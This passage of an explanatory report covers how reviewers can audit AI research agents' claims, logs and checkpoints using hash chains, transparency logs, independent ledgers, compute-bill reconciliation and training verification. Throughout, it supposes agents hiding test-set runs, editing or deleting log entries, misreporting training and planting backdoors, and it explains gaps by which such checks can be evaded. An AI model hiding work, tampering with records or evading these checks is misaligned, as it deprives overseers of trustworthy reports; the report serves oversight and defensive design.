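- **From idea to implementation.** In a traffic forecasting project, XCIENTIST was supposed to add corrections to an existing model's predictions. Its first version replaced the model instead, and did worse. Presenting that score as a test of the planned correction would have been drift.
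- **From experiment to claim.** An agent might credit the filter with a gain when the filtered runs had also trained for longer.

Their main measure is the audit claim drift rate (CDR):

CDR = (drifted claims + unverifiable claims) / all claims checked

XCIENTIST's rates ranged from 3.6% to 16.7% across three research tasks and three kinds of mismatch. They were lower than those of all three rival systems in each of the nine comparisons, where the rivals' rates ranged from 10% to 100%. The measure's name is misleading because a claim also counts against a system when the auditor can't find the records to check it. The totals across the nine comparisons separate mismatches from claims that couldn't be checked. The last column includes a second review, in which the model GPT-6 Astra searched for more evidence on the unverifiable claims.

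| System | Claims checked | Mismatches found at first | Unverifiable at first | Mismatches after second review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XCIENTIST | 362 | 3 (0.8%) | 26 (7.2%) | 4 (1.1%) |
| EvoScientist | 111 | 1 (0.9%) | 56 (50.5%) | 9 (8.1%) |
| InternAgent-1.5 | 111 | 6 (5.4%) | 65 (58.6%) | 16 (14.4%) |
| AI Scientist v2 | 122 | 7 (5.7%) | 51 (41.8%) | 23 (18.9%) |

*A claim counts more than once if the auditor checked it for more than one kind of mismatch.*

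At first, EvoScientist had almost the same rate of confirmed mismatches as XCIENTIST, mainly because half of EvoScientist's claims could not be checked. With more evidence, most of the three rivals' unverifiable claims turned out to be fine, but 34 of 172 did not. A missing record can therefore hide a false claim, but it is not a sign that a claim is false.

The comparison favours XCIENTIST in some ways. Its developers designed the audit, which checks for the kinds of records that XCIENTIST keeps. The auditor judged each system on its own claims, and XCIENTIST made about three times as many as any rival, so many easy claims could have lowered its rate. The labels are also uncertain. People who reviewed 20 of them with further evidence changed six, all to "supported". The results are good evidence that XCIENTIST's claims are easier to check, but weaker evidence that they are more often true.

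### Steps and reasons that the record misses

A provenance graph can contain only what its software records. PROV-AGENT captures a function only if a developer has tagged it, and a model call only if it goes through a special wrapper. In the filter study, the agent could open a Python session, try five thresholds on the test set, and then launch an official run with the best one. The graph would show a complete path from the 63.0% back to the approval but would omit the leakage.

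Logging at a lower level narrows this gap. A system that records every command and file change in the workspace would probably catch the Python session, unless the agent worked on another machine. The company's computing bill is a cruder check that doesn't depend on the agent's tools. The study's 40 runs should have used 320 GPU-hours. If the cluster charged for 360, five runs' worth of computing is unexplained. This check would miss small experiments, such as trying a threshold on a few thousand examples, which may take only minutes.

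Brueckner and colleagues separate actions from explanations unusually clearly by keeping two records. Their software logs the agent's actions and the files they touch, and the agent has no tool for writing to this log. The agent records its hypotheses, decisions and reasons in a separate notebook. The log doesn't yet capture the software environment. In the company's own test on 20 research prompts, every result came with a description of the environment written by the agent.

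A deeper problem with the notebook is that a model's account of its own reasoning is known to be unreliable, as Brueckner and colleagues note. If the agent writes that it chose a threshold "to preserve data diversity", it may really have chosen it because of a test score it saw earlier. The same problem affects the rationale in each of Wong's log entries and the model responses in PROV-AGENT, which Souza and colleagues treat as showing the reasoning behind a decision. From these records, a reviewer can establish only that the model produced certain words at a certain time.

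Stated reasons are still worth keeping because a reviewer can test some of them. If the agent says it chose the threshold for diversity, it should have measured diversity before choosing, and the reviewer can check the observed log for that measurement. If the agent looked only at test scores, its explanation is hard to believe.

### What to keep and what to discard

Some projects can keep everything. *Scientist World* preserves every attempt, including the failures, as a separate Git repository with the agent's log, code and scores, and the collection covers about 6,400 hours of work. Large training runs are harder to keep in full because their checkpoints take up so much space. At four bytes per parameter, a model with 1 billion parameters takes up 4 gigabytes. A common type of optimizer stores two more numbers per parameter, which brings a full checkpoint to 12 gigabytes. Ten checkpoints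 from each of the filter study's 40 runs would fill 4.8 terabytes, while the hashes of those checkpoints would fit in about 13 kilobytes.

A hash can confirm that a surviving file is the original, but it can't restore a deleted one. Repeating the run may not recreate the file exactly, because results vary between GPUs. Full copies of the checkpoints that the agent scored or resumed from are therefore worth keeping, and the others can be deleted. Large datasets need fewer copies because tools such as W&B can store a dataset's location and checksum (a type of hash) without uploading it, although this helps only as long as the original stays where it is.

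Agent logs can grow very large because the model usually receives the whole conversation again at every call. If an agent makes 500 calls and each adds 2,000 tokens, the conversation contains 1 million tokens, but saving the full context of every call would take about 250 million. Storing each message once, with a list of the messages that went into each call, preserves the same information in far less space.

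The time people must spend is harder to reduce. *Against mandatory prompt disclosure in AI-assisted scholarship* points out that even modest use of a language model on a writing project can produce hundreds of prompts, and that finding, redacting and organising them may take many hours. With automatic logging, nobody has to search for the prompts, but someone still has to decide what outsiders may see. Yin and colleagues suggest tiers, with identifiers and hashes for most files and detailed evidence links for selected claims.

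A reasonable minimum for the filter study would be:

| Layer | Keep for every run | Safe to thin out or discard |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Commit and uncommitted changes | Nothing, since the files are small |
| Configuration | Every value the program used, including defaults | Nothing |
| Data | Hash and location of each version, including the test set | Extra copies of large datasets |
| Software | Container image, or all library versions | Duplicate images |
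| Hardware and seed | GPU model, number of processes, all seeds | Second-by-second GPU readings |
| Metrics | Every evaluation score, with its checkpoint and test set | Some of the training-loss readings |
| Output files | Hashes of all checkpoints, and full copies of those the agent scored or resumed from | Other intermediate checkpoints |
| Agent activity | Model name, messages, tool calls and results, in order | Repeated copies of the same context |
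| Decisions and approvals | Options, choice, approved specification and approver | Nothing |

Sampling is safe for readings that change smoothly, such as GPU use, but not for the list of runs. If the log kept a random half of the 40 runs, a reviewer couldn't tell whether the agent had reported the best of many attempts. People should set the deletion rules before the study starts, because an agent that chooses what to delete can remove the evidence of a shortcut while appearing to save space. When the system deletes something, the log should keep an entry for it. Yin and colleagues require this for redaction, since a reviewer otherwise can't tell private evidence from evidence that never existed.

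## How can reviewers trust records an agent might alter?

Reviewers can put little trust in the filter study's records if the agent can rewrite them, and an agent can usually rewrite a log it keeps in the same folder as its code. Cryptography makes later changes easy to detect, but it can't show that a score was real or that the log includes every run. To check those things, reviewers need a second record that the agent can't write to.

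### Integrity, authenticity and completeness

A log entry that gives run 23 a score of 63.0% has *integrity* if nobody has changed it since the logging software wrote it. It has *authenticity* if it came from the process it names, in this case the evaluation program, rather than from the agent typing in a number. *Completeness* is a property of the whole log and means that nothing is missing. If the agent made another run and the log has no entry for it, the log is incomplete, even if every entry in it is genuine.

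An entry can also contain too little detail to be useful. *Auditable Agents* (2026) gives the example of a log that shows a database call but omits the query and the data returned. In the filter study, the equivalent would be an entry for a training job without its configuration.

### Hashes and hash chains

Most of these systems compute hashes with SHA-256, which always outputs 256 bits. Nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. A reviewer who holds yesterday's hash of a log can therefore tell whether today's log is identical. But a log grows all day, so a single hash of the whole file soon goes out of date.

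A hash chain solves this by including the previous entry's hash in the calculation of each new one. Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, gives the rule, here slightly simplified:

h_i = SHA-256(h_(i−1) ‖ e_i)

Here e_i is entry number i, written in a fixed format, and ‖ means joining two pieces of data end to end. The first entry uses an agreed starting value. Suppose part of the filter study's log has three entries (the hashes are invented, and much shorter than real ones):

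| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Run 21, filtered, 61.9% | 0000 | 3fa9 |
| 2 | Run 22, filtered, 61.2% | 3fa9 | b07c |
| 3 | Run 23, filtered, 63.0% | b07c | 52de |

If the agent changes run 22's score to 62.7%, the hash of entry 2 is no longer b07c. The agent could store the new hash instead, but entry 3 would still contain b07c. If the agent also recalculates entry 3, that entry's hash is no longer 52de, and the chain is consistent again. A reviewer would notice only if they had a copy of 52de from before the change. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for controlling what agents may do, therefore lets operators copy the latest hash to storage outside the system, which is called anchoring.

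An agent can tamper with the last entry undetected, even without rewriting the whole chain. If it deletes the last of three entries, the first two still form a valid chain. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) edited and deleted entries at ten positions in a log of 10,000. The chain alone exposed the changes at every tested position except the final entry. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) reports that its log has the same gap because it doesn't record how long the chain should be.

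### Merkle trees, signatures and transparency logs

A reviewer who wants to check one entry in a long chain has to recalculate much of it. A Merkle tree makes this quicker by combining hashes in pairs. For the three entries above, it works like this:

1. Hash each entry separately to get L1, L2 and L3.
2. Hash L1 and L2 together to get A. L3 has no partner, so in Bindschaedler and colleagues' version it is paired with itself to get B.
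3. Hash A and B together to get the root, a single hash that depends on all three entries.

To check that run 22's entry is in the log, a reviewer needs only the entry, L1, B and the published root. The reviewer calculates L2 from the entry, then A, then the root, and compares the result with the published root. The other entries can stay confidential. Doubling the log adds only one hash to this proof, so a log with a million entries needs about 20 hashes. *Right to History* (2026) cites an earlier design in which a log of 80 million events needed a 3-kilobyte proof.

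Digital signatures help reviewers check a record's authenticity. The signer uses a private key to calculate a signature from an entry or a root, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. A valid signature shows that someone with access to the private key signed those exact contents. In *Context Lineage Assurance for Non-Human Identities in Critical Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), each agent signs its own log entries. That helps establish which agent made a statement, but a reviewer of the filter study would rather have the 63.0% signed by the evaluation service, with a key that the agent can't use.

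An append-only transparency log combines these tools. Its operator adds entries to a Merkle tree and regularly publishes a signed root. The best-known example is Certificate Transparency, which records the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. The operator can prove that an entry is in the log and that the log has only grown. Suppose yesterday's log held the first two entries, so its root was A. Today the operator supplies B, and the reviewer checks that A and B together produce today's root. If they do, the first two entries haven't changed.

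An operator could still keep two versions of the log and show a different one to each reviewer. Both would pass every internal check, so the reviewers have to compare roots. Bindschaedler and colleagues publish their roots on a blockchain, a public ledger that no single party controls, at an estimated cost of $2.30 per 100,000 events. They accept that this is unnecessary for internal audits, where storage that allows no overwriting is enough. Convincing outsiders is harder. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that if a company controls its own append-only log, outsiders still have to trust the company. A simple remedy would be to give the roots to an outside auditor each day.

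### False entries and missing entries

All of these tools protect whatever the recorder wrote, even if it is false. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Hearsay* with an agent's harness, the software that passes messages between the model and its tools and usually writes the log. They added a hash chain to one harness's log, then made the harness omit a model reply in 14 runs and insert a sentence the model never produced in another 14. The log still passed the hash-chain check in all 28 runs.

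Logs can omit tool calls even when nobody has tampered with the harness. In 19 of 28 unmodified runs, SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, produced logs that looked complete but were missing tool calls. When the model sent several calls at once, or a call with an invalid argument, the harness rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection.

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves that more cryptography can't reveal runs the agent left out of the log. Applied to the filter study, the proof compares a history in which the agent made 40 runs and logged them all with one in which it made 50 and logged only the same 40. The entries, hashes and signatures are identical in both, so any test that uses only the log must give the same answer for both, and an answer of "complete" would be wrong for the second. The reviewer needs evidence that differs between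 the two, such as a record of the computing the agent used.

Crashes can also leave a log incomplete. Shaw studied a service that decides whether agents may take particular actions and records each decision. When the database was set to confirm entries before saving them to disk, crashes erased seven decisions that the service had already sent out, yet every chain still passed verification. Shaw also tested a safer setting, under which the service saves each decision before sending it. In 70 runs with deliberate faults, such as crashes and full disks, Shaw found no missing decisions among 155,946 requests.

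A company could apply the same rule to training by having its job scheduler, the system that assigns jobs to GPUs, refuse any job without a saved registry entry. The registry might then list jobs that never ran, just as the service in Shaw's tests recorded decisions for 287 requests that received no answer. These extra entries are a much easier problem for a reviewer than a job that ran without an entry.

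### Keeping the recorder out of the agent's reach

*AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026), an October post from the nonprofit AI evaluator METR, argues that companies should treat the systems that record and display agents' actions as security-critical. Rein observes that current agents still seem fairly bad at hiding misbehavior, and that recent incidents left plenty of evidence in logs and reasoning traces. But that evidence is useful only if the agent can't interfere with it. Theodoro (2026) notes in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* that agents have already tampered with their own records.

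Rein is right to include display, because reviewers rarely read a log in its stored form. They use a viewer that formats, shortens and searches it, so even a perfect log doesn't help if the viewer leaves out the important line. Rein recommends treating everything an agent produces as untrusted input, as a web developer treats text from a stranger.

For the filter study, this means running the recorder under a separate account, preferably on a separate machine. The agent can submit entries but can't edit or delete them, and it has no access to the signing keys or the recorder's settings. Entries about jobs and scores should come directly from the scheduler and the evaluation service. These precautions are worth taking even if nobody suspects the agent, since it could accidentally delete a log while tidying its workspace.

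Dai and colleagues examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the framework's own software. They built an alternative that keeps a ledger outside the framework, recording activity at two points the framework has to go through. One part logs all messages to and from the model, and the other logs the processes that start and the files that change. A program then compares this ledger with the framework's own log, treating entries found only in the ledger as omissions and entries found only in the log as fabricated or altered.

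In the cleanest test, the team fixed the comparison rules before collecting any logs, and the program found 64 of 66 planted alterations. On 84 unaltered logs, its check for fabrications raised no false alarms, and its check for omissions flagged 15, all because calls were really missing from SWE-agent's logs. Careful reading was much less effective. In an earlier set, a majority of human readers identified 37% of altered logs and wrongly suspected 10% of unaltered ones.

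The team also built a harness that changed a failed software test into a pass before the result reached the model or the log, so the message ledger contained the same false result as the log. The other part of the ledger had recorded the test program's exit code, which indicates success or failure, and this revealed the false pass in all 11 runs where a test had failed. An auditor of training runs would likewise want records from the scheduler and file storage as well as the agent's conversation.

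All this assumes that the harness can't reach the model by another route and that whoever runs the ledger is honest. Dai and colleagues enforced the first assumption by blocking every other network connection. To check the second, they compared the ledger with the model provider's own copies of 708 calls, and all matched.

### What tamper-evident logging costs

Reported overheads are small, though most were measured on a single machine. The largest relative overhead is in *AuditWeave* (2026), a logging library for AI-assisted work, which takes 93 times as long to record an event with a hash chain as to add it to an ordinary list in memory. It can still record about 44,600 events a second on one processor core.

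| Source | Measured cost | Assumptions and limits |
|---|---|---|
| Bindschaedler and colleagues | 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event, against 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for plain logging | Every action reaches the recorder. Entries written after an attacker takes over the machine may be false |
| *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* | About 174 microseconds per request, including identity checks | No test under heavy load. Deletions from the end go unnoticed |
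| *AuditWeave* | About 44,600 events a second | Single-core benchmark |
| Shaw | About 45% of the server's time per decision at low load, and a median limit of 58.5 decisions a second per chain | Tests on one laptop, with no power failures |
| Dai and colleagues | A ledger 1.08 times the size of the logs it checks, or 2.78 times as the team stored it | Honest operator, and no way around the ledger |

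If the filter study's agent took 10,000 actions, Bindschaedler and colleagues' recorder would need about half a second and 5 megabytes to log them, which is negligible compared with 320 GPU-hours.

Shaw's limit is more serious because each entry must reach the disk before the next one can join the chain. If 30,000 agents shared one chain that could record 58.5 decisions a second, each agent could act only about once every eight and a half minutes. The obvious solution is a separate chain for each experiment, but the company would then need a protected list of the chains. Without that list, all of an experiment's records could disappear without breaking any of the remaining chains.

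### Eighty GPU-hours without a run

The computing bill is a good independent check on the registry, because it comes from the job scheduler and the agent normally doesn't need permission to edit it. The filter study's 40 registered runs account for 320 GPU-hours. If the scheduler billed 400, the unexplained 80 GPU-hours would be enough for ten more runs.

They don't prove that there were ten more runs. Forty runs that took 10 GPU-hours each would also add up to 400. The scheduler's records for individual jobs can help to separate the possible explanations:

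| Innocent explanation | What the job records would show |
|---|---|
| Runs crashed and the agent restarted them | Short jobs that ended in errors, with the same settings as registered runs |
| The GPUs were slower than expected | Forty jobs of about 10 GPU-hours, with the approved number of training steps |
| The agent also used GPUs for evaluation or to filter the data | Jobs running the evaluation or filtering script |
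| The agent reserved GPUs that then sat idle | Billed time with almost no GPU activity |
| A colleague charged work to the same project | Jobs submitted from another person's account |
| The registry was offline for a while | Ordinary jobs during a known outage, with failed attempts to register them |

So the reviewer should next match each job that makes up the 400 GPU-hours to a registry entry, and each registry entry to a job. A job without an entry may be a hidden run, and an entry without a job may be a score that no run produced. Comparing only the totals could miss both, because one hidden run and one invented run would cancel out.

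Zhao describes a similar case, in which an agent's signed log lists three emails but the mail server shows four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth without logging it, the log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the account. Zhao calls the case "undecidable" until another record identifies the sender. The missing GPU-hours are also undecidable until someone has matched the jobs.

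Suppose the reviewer finds ten unregistered 8-hour jobs, all filtered runs that the agent launched. The reviewer should then ask for their scores and checkpoints. If the reported 63.0% is an average of 20 filtered runs, and the agent dropped the worst 10 of 30, the omission raised the average by only about 0.4 points, given the spread of 0.8 points between seeds. That wouldn't explain a two-point gain. But if the agent used the ten jobs to choose a threshold on the test questions, the whole comparison is suspect.

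The bill can't reveal experiments too small to change it noticeably, but Theodoro's method can sometimes use the overlap between two incomplete logs to estimate how many small actions are missing from both. Suppose the agent's trace lists 60 occasions when it read test scores, the storage system lists 50, and 40 appear in both. If the logs lose entries independently, the estimated total is 60 × 50 / 40 = 75. The two logs together contain 70 different occasions, so about five are missing from both.

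Theodoro tested the approach by shutting down, partway through each run, the programs that forwarded the agent's activity logs. On average, 6.8% of actions then appeared in no log. Theodoro excluded 23 runs because of technical faults. In 269 of the remaining 277, the 95% interval for the total number of actions contained the true number. This result depended on combining the two activity logs with a record of the final state of the agent's environment. With only the logs, which had failed together, the interval contained the true number in just 10 runs.

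The method is much less suitable for detecting concealment. In a simulation where the logs were a fifth more likely to lose actions that left no trace in the final state, the interval contained the true number only 18.7% of the time, and the error could not be seen from the result. An agent that chose which actions to hide could easily cause that kind of loss.

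## How can a checkpoint be traced to the training that produced it?

A checkpoint is mostly a long list of numbers that don't identify the data or settings used to produce them. To trace it, a reviewer can look for signed claims about the training, repeat part of the training, or compare the weights with those of other checkpoints. Signed claims can cover every detail but depend on the signer's honesty. Comparing weights requires no records, but it reveals little beyond whether two models are related.

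### Lineage as a graph

If a run continues from start to finish, each of its checkpoints has one parent and the lineage is a straight line. The lineage becomes a graph once people or agents reuse checkpoints. It branches when two runs start from the same checkpoint. In the filter study, run 23 resumed from a checkpoint of run 17, so if run 17 also continued past that checkpoint, the two final models share an ancestor. Lineages merge when someone averages the weights of several models, which gives the new checkpoint several parents.

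Distillation is harder to represent. A new model, the student, learns to imitate the outputs of an existing one, the teacher. The student may start from random weights, but much of its behaviour still comes from the teacher through the training data. The graph therefore has to connect the teacher to the data it generated, and that data to the student.

A genuine score can be misleading if the record doesn't link the checkpoint to every training run that produced it. For example, the agent might average the final weights of three filtered runs and report the merged model's 63.0% as the score of run 23. Averaging can raise accuracy by itself, so some of the gain over a single unfiltered model might come from averaging rather than the filter.

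### What a signature establishes

*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes attaching signed claims to every checkpoint. The training claims cover the data, code, software environment, hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate), computing hardware, and details of the run such as its start and end times and a checksum of its log. The signature covers these claims together with the checkpoint's hash, so nobody can move them to a different file undetected. The list has no separate entry for the parent checkpoint, so a company that wanted to trace lineage would have to add one, or several for a merged model.

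A program called a promotion gate then checks the claims before anyone can use the checkpoint for further training or deployment. It can allow the checkpoint, block it, or quarantine it until a person reviews it, and it records the reason. With such a gate, run 23 could have resumed from run 17's checkpoint only if that checkpoint came with acceptable claims of its own.

A valid signature prevents the signer from later denying that they made a claim about training, but it doesn't show that the claim is true. For example, an agent could train for 22,000 steps and validly sign a claim that it trained for 20,000.

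Even when a training service signs claims from its own records, those records may show only which script it launched, and the script could have loaded weights or data that the service didn't record. Tan and colleagues don't assume that signed records will always exist or be reliable, and they accept that subtle backdoors (hidden behaviours triggered by a rare input) can pass the gate's static checks. Their position paper includes an evaluation plan but no results yet.

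### Repeating short stretches of training

A more demanding test is to repeat a short stretch of the training. If the verifier starts from the same saved state and uses the same data in the same order, a few dozen steps should produce the same weights, apart from small floating-point differences. Repeating the whole run from a new random start would not test this, because it would produce different but equally valid weights.

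In 2021, Jia and colleagues proposed a method called proof-of-learning. The trainer saves checkpoints throughout the run and records the data used between them. A verifier then checks this record by repeating some of the training between checkpoints. Later researchers showed that a dishonest trainer could forge records that passed this check with less computation than honest training requires.

Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, adapted the idea to scientific work, where nobody knows the final training procedure until they have tried a few. The trainer experiments freely at first, and the protocol begins when there is a run worth verifying:

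1. The trainer posts a blueprint to a tamper-evident ledger. It fixes the dataset, the model's architecture, the settings and the procedure before the run starts.
2. The trainer divides the run into segments of 50 steps. For each one, the trainer saves the starting checkpoint, the list of data batches and the final weights. After each epoch (one pass through the data), the trainer posts a single hash, the root of a Merkle tree, that covers that epoch's segments.
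3. A random number that did not exist when the trainer posted the hash selects the segments to check. The tests used ten.
4. The verifier restores each selected starting checkpoint, repeats the 50 steps and compares the result with the trainer's.

The comparison uses a relative error:

e = ‖ŵ − w′‖ / ‖ŵ − w‖

Here w stands for the weights at the start of the segment, w′ for the trainer's weights at the end, and ŵ for the verifier's weights at the end. The bars mean the distance between two sets of weights. The error is close to zero if the trainer did the work, because ŵ and w′ are then nearly equal. It is exactly 1 if the trainer skipped the work and resubmitted the starting weights, because w′ then equals w. The verifier repeats segments of their own honest run and sets the maximum allowed error at ten times the largest error they find.

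SciCheck also has a statistical judge, which compares the trainer's gradient statistics with those from the verifier's own run. (Gradients are the quantities that determine how each step changes the weights.)

Nguyen and colleagues tested SciCheck on 2,700 runs of three small neural networks with 100,000 to 500,000 parameters. SciCheck rejected every run in which they had reversed the sign of part of the gradients or corrupted some of the training data. In other runs, the trainer stopped early and fabricated the rest. When 10% of a run was fabricated, SciCheck accepted between 31% and 47% of the fakes, depending on the network. It accepted 2% to 4% when 30% was fabricated, and none when 50% was. It also rejected 4.4% of the honest runs of one network, but none of the honest runs of the other two.

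Nearly all the detection came from repeating segments of the run. The statistical judge is nearly useless against fabrication, because the cheat had filled the gap with slightly altered statistics from the genuine part of the run. None of the statistical detectors the team tried separated these runs from honest ones much better than chance.

Verification took 1.5 to 2.3 times as long as training the model again. Most of that time went on the verifier's own reference run, and repeating the ten segments took less than 1.5 seconds. In the main experiment, each reference run was used to check 60 submissions. An organisation that makes many runs under the same blueprint could also reuse a reference run across them.

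The guarantee assumes, among other things, that the verifier is honest. The protocol as described also doesn't require the segments to join up, which matters a great deal for lineage because a trainer could submit honest segments from one run and the final model from another. Nguyen and colleagues point out that the verifier could close this gap using only the hashes, by checking that each segment ends where the next begins and that the last one ends at the submitted model.

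SciCheck also doesn't cover what the trainer did before posting the blueprint. The filter study's agent could try five thresholds on the test questions, post a blueprint containing the best one, train exactly as the blueprint specifies, and pass the check.

### How many segments to check

Let s be the share of segments that the trainer fabricated and k the number that the verifier checks. Each check has a probability of about 1 − s of landing on a genuine segment, so all of them miss with probability (1 − s)^k. The probability of catching the trainer is therefore at least

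P = 1 − (1 − s)^k

With 10% of the run fabricated and ten checks, this gives 65%, so about a third of the fakes should pass, roughly as in the SciCheck tests. To find how many checks give a 95% chance of detection, set P to 0.95 and solve for k:

k ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − s)

Suppose a filter study run has 20,000 steps, divided into 1,000 segments of 20. The run took 8 GPU-hours, so repeating one segment takes about half a GPU-minute.

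| Fabricated share of the run | Segments to check for 95% detection | Cost of checking one run |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 0.2 GPU-hours |
| 5% | 59 | 0.5 GPU-hours |
| 1% | 299 | 2.4 GPU-hours |
| One segment in 1,000 | 950, all different | 7.6 GPU-hours |

The last row needs a different calculation. For s = 0.1%, the formula gives 2,995 checks, three times as many as there are segments, because it allows the verifier to pick the same segment repeatedly. If the verifier never repeats a pick, the chance that k segments include the altered one is simply k/1,000. A 95% chance therefore requires 950 of them, which is nearly the whole run. (Avoiding repeats helps in the other rows too. At 1%, 258 different segments would be enough.)

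Faking 1% of a run saves little computing, so a trainer who skips work for that reason has to fake much more, and random checks are good at catching that. They would very probably miss a small, deliberate change, such as an agent training on the test questions or planting a backdoor over 20 steps. In SciCheck's tests, the chance of catching one altered segment would have been between 1.5% and 12%.

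Checking 59 segments in each of the study's 40 runs would take about 19 GPU-hours. Adding two reference runs, one filtered and one unfiltered, would bring the total to 35 GPU-hours, or 11% of the original compute. This assumes that all the runs on each side of the comparison used the same blueprint.

Storage is a bigger obstacle. At 12 gigabytes each, full checkpoints for 1,000 segments would fill 12 terabytes per run. After every epoch, SciCheck selects segments to check and lets the trainer delete the other checkpoints, which reduces the storage needed. But language models are often trained on most of their data only once, so there may be just one epoch and nothing to delete until the end. Selecting segments early is also risky, because once the trainer has seen all ten selections, they know nobody will check the rest of the run. As one fix, Nguyen and colleagues suggest deciding separately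 for each segment, with a fixed probability, whether to check it.

### Checking each step as it happens

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a program that runs alongside the training code and records every step. Each record contains a fingerprint of the weights before and after the step, a hash of the optimizer's state, and hashes of the data batch. A separate pseudorandom draw for each step, made only after its record is fixed, determines whether the program repeats that step, which happens 1% of the time. The program signs each record and links it to the previous one.

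The trainer's machine does all this work, so the verifier can check the signed chain on a single processor core, without a GPU. Each step must begin with the weights that the previous step ended with, and the submitted checkpoint must match a fingerprint in the chain. These checks stop a trainer from submitting the segments of one run with the model of another, which SciCheck does not prevent.

Hashing billions of weights at every step would be slow, so the fingerprinting method multiplies each weight matrix by a fixed, much narrower matrix and hashes the smaller result. Changing just a few weights in any row of the weight matrix always alters that result, so a cheat must adjust many weights together to keep the fingerprint unchanged.

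A reviewer can also use the chain to look for test questions in the training data. Its data hashes cover every short sequence of tokens, the word fragments that language models process, so the reviewer can hash the test questions the same way and search for matches. Unlike the repeated steps, this search covers the whole run, but it should miss reworded questions because different tokens produce different hashes.

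Liu and Sharma tested the system on models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. In the main benchmark, which ran the largest model on two GPUs, training took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. At that rate, the filter study would need up to 381 GPU-hours instead of 320. The overhead was lowest when a run was split across several GPUs, because the program could copy data while the GPUs were waiting for one another. A run on one GPU might therefore slow down more.

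On a 100-million-parameter model, the system almost always detected undeclared additions, removals and substitutions of data in amounts that earlier research had found sufficient to poison a model. It also almost always detected random changes to the weights. When the researchers trained a model to keep its fingerprint while changing its behaviour, they could not change the behaviour much without damaging the model.

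Small changes are still hard to detect. If each altered step has a 1% chance of being repeated, the same formula applies, with k as the number of altered steps. A single altered step would escape detection 99% of the time, and a cheat would have to alter 299 steps before the chance of detection reached 95%. The proven guarantee is even weaker against someone who designs a change to leave both the fingerprint and the optimizer's state intact, because detection then depends on comparing one randomly chosen weight from the entire model.

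The hardest assumption to accept is that the trainer can't tamper with a recording program running on the trainer's machine. Liu and Sharma protect the program by scrambling its code and monitoring the surrounding Python software, which they describe as an engineering trade-off. Their formal proofs assume a stronger but slower cryptographic method. A research agent that can run code on the same machine can study the recording program, so inside a company the training service should start the program and run it where the agent can't access it.

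The verifier must also already know and trust the state in which training began. In the filter study, run 23 began from a checkpoint of run 17, so the reviewer needs run 17's chain as well. The system certifies only training. It can record an evaluation's inputs and outputs, but the public leaderboard built on it doesn't verify how the answers were marked. A perfect chain would therefore show which training produced the model behind the 63.0% result, but it wouldn't verify the result.

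### Proving every step

In principle, cryptography could remove the need for sampling. A zero-knowledge proof lets a verifier check that a statement is true without seeing the private information behind it. A zero-knowledge proof of training would show that a model was produced by running a particular algorithm on particular data, while keeping the data and weights secret. It would not hide the training procedure, as *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out, because the verifier has to know which procedure the proof is about.

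Proving a training step takes much longer than running it, because the proof must account for every intermediate value in the calculation and uses a kind of arithmetic that AI chips aren't built for. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reviews the current systems. For language models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, proving one step of low-rank fine-tuning takes two to four minutes on a data-centre GPU, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. Low-rank fine-tuning is a comparatively easy case, since it trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) reports only 17 to 31 seconds per step, but Xia and colleagues found no model size for that figure, so it is hard to compare.

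These numbers are still a big improvement. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kaizen, a 2024 system, took about 15 minutes to prove each training step for VGG-11, an old and fairly small image classifier. But if the 1,000-fold ratio held for the filter study, proving a single 8-hour run would take 8,000 GPU-hours. The study trains all the weights, so the proof would probably take even more.

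Liang and colleagues avoid the computation needed to prove a training run by proving a checkpoint's test scores instead. The trainer commits to a checkpoint, which fixes its weights without revealing them. The auditor then chooses test questions, and the trainer proves what the checkpoint scored on them. The trainer can't tune the model to the questions because the weights are fixed before the trainer sees them. The computation required doesn't depend on how long the training lasted. For models of 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, proving the main operations took 41 to 59 seconds, and checking the proof took less than half a second. However, the proof contains no information about how the checkpoint was produced, so it can't establish lineage.

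A reviewer inside the company rarely needs zero-knowledge proofs. If they are allowed to see the weights and data, they can repeat training steps or choose new test questions themselves, with a tiny fraction of the computation. The proofs are mainly useful when an outside auditor isn't allowed to see the weights or the data.

### Evidence in the weights

When training records are missing or untrusted, the weights may still contain evidence of which earlier checkpoint they came from, because further training usually changes weights much less than restarting from a new random initialization would.

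Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, look for these signs in residual networks, a group that includes nearly all language models. Each block of such a network computes a correction and adds it to its input. For each block they multiply the weight matrices that produce the correction, which gives one square matrix, M. In trained networks, M tends to have a strong component along its diagonal, whatever the model's ancestry. That component would make unrelated models look alike, so the method subtracts it:

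R = M − (tr(M)/d) · I

Here tr(M) is the sum of the diagonal entries, d is the number of rows, and I is the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The remainder is specific to the model. The method matches the blocks of two checkpoints, measures how similar their remainders are, and averages the results. Related checkpoints usually score close to 1 and unrelated ones close to 0.

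Among 45 pairs of small language models with about 30 million parameters, every related pair scored at least 0.855, and no unrelated pair scored above 0.004. The lowest related score came after the researchers deleted 70% of the weights. They also compared Meta's LLaMA-2 with ten public models of the same shape. Two known descendants scored above 0.99. A third, CodeLlama, had been trained much further and scored 0.336. None of the seven independently trained models scored above 0.0004.

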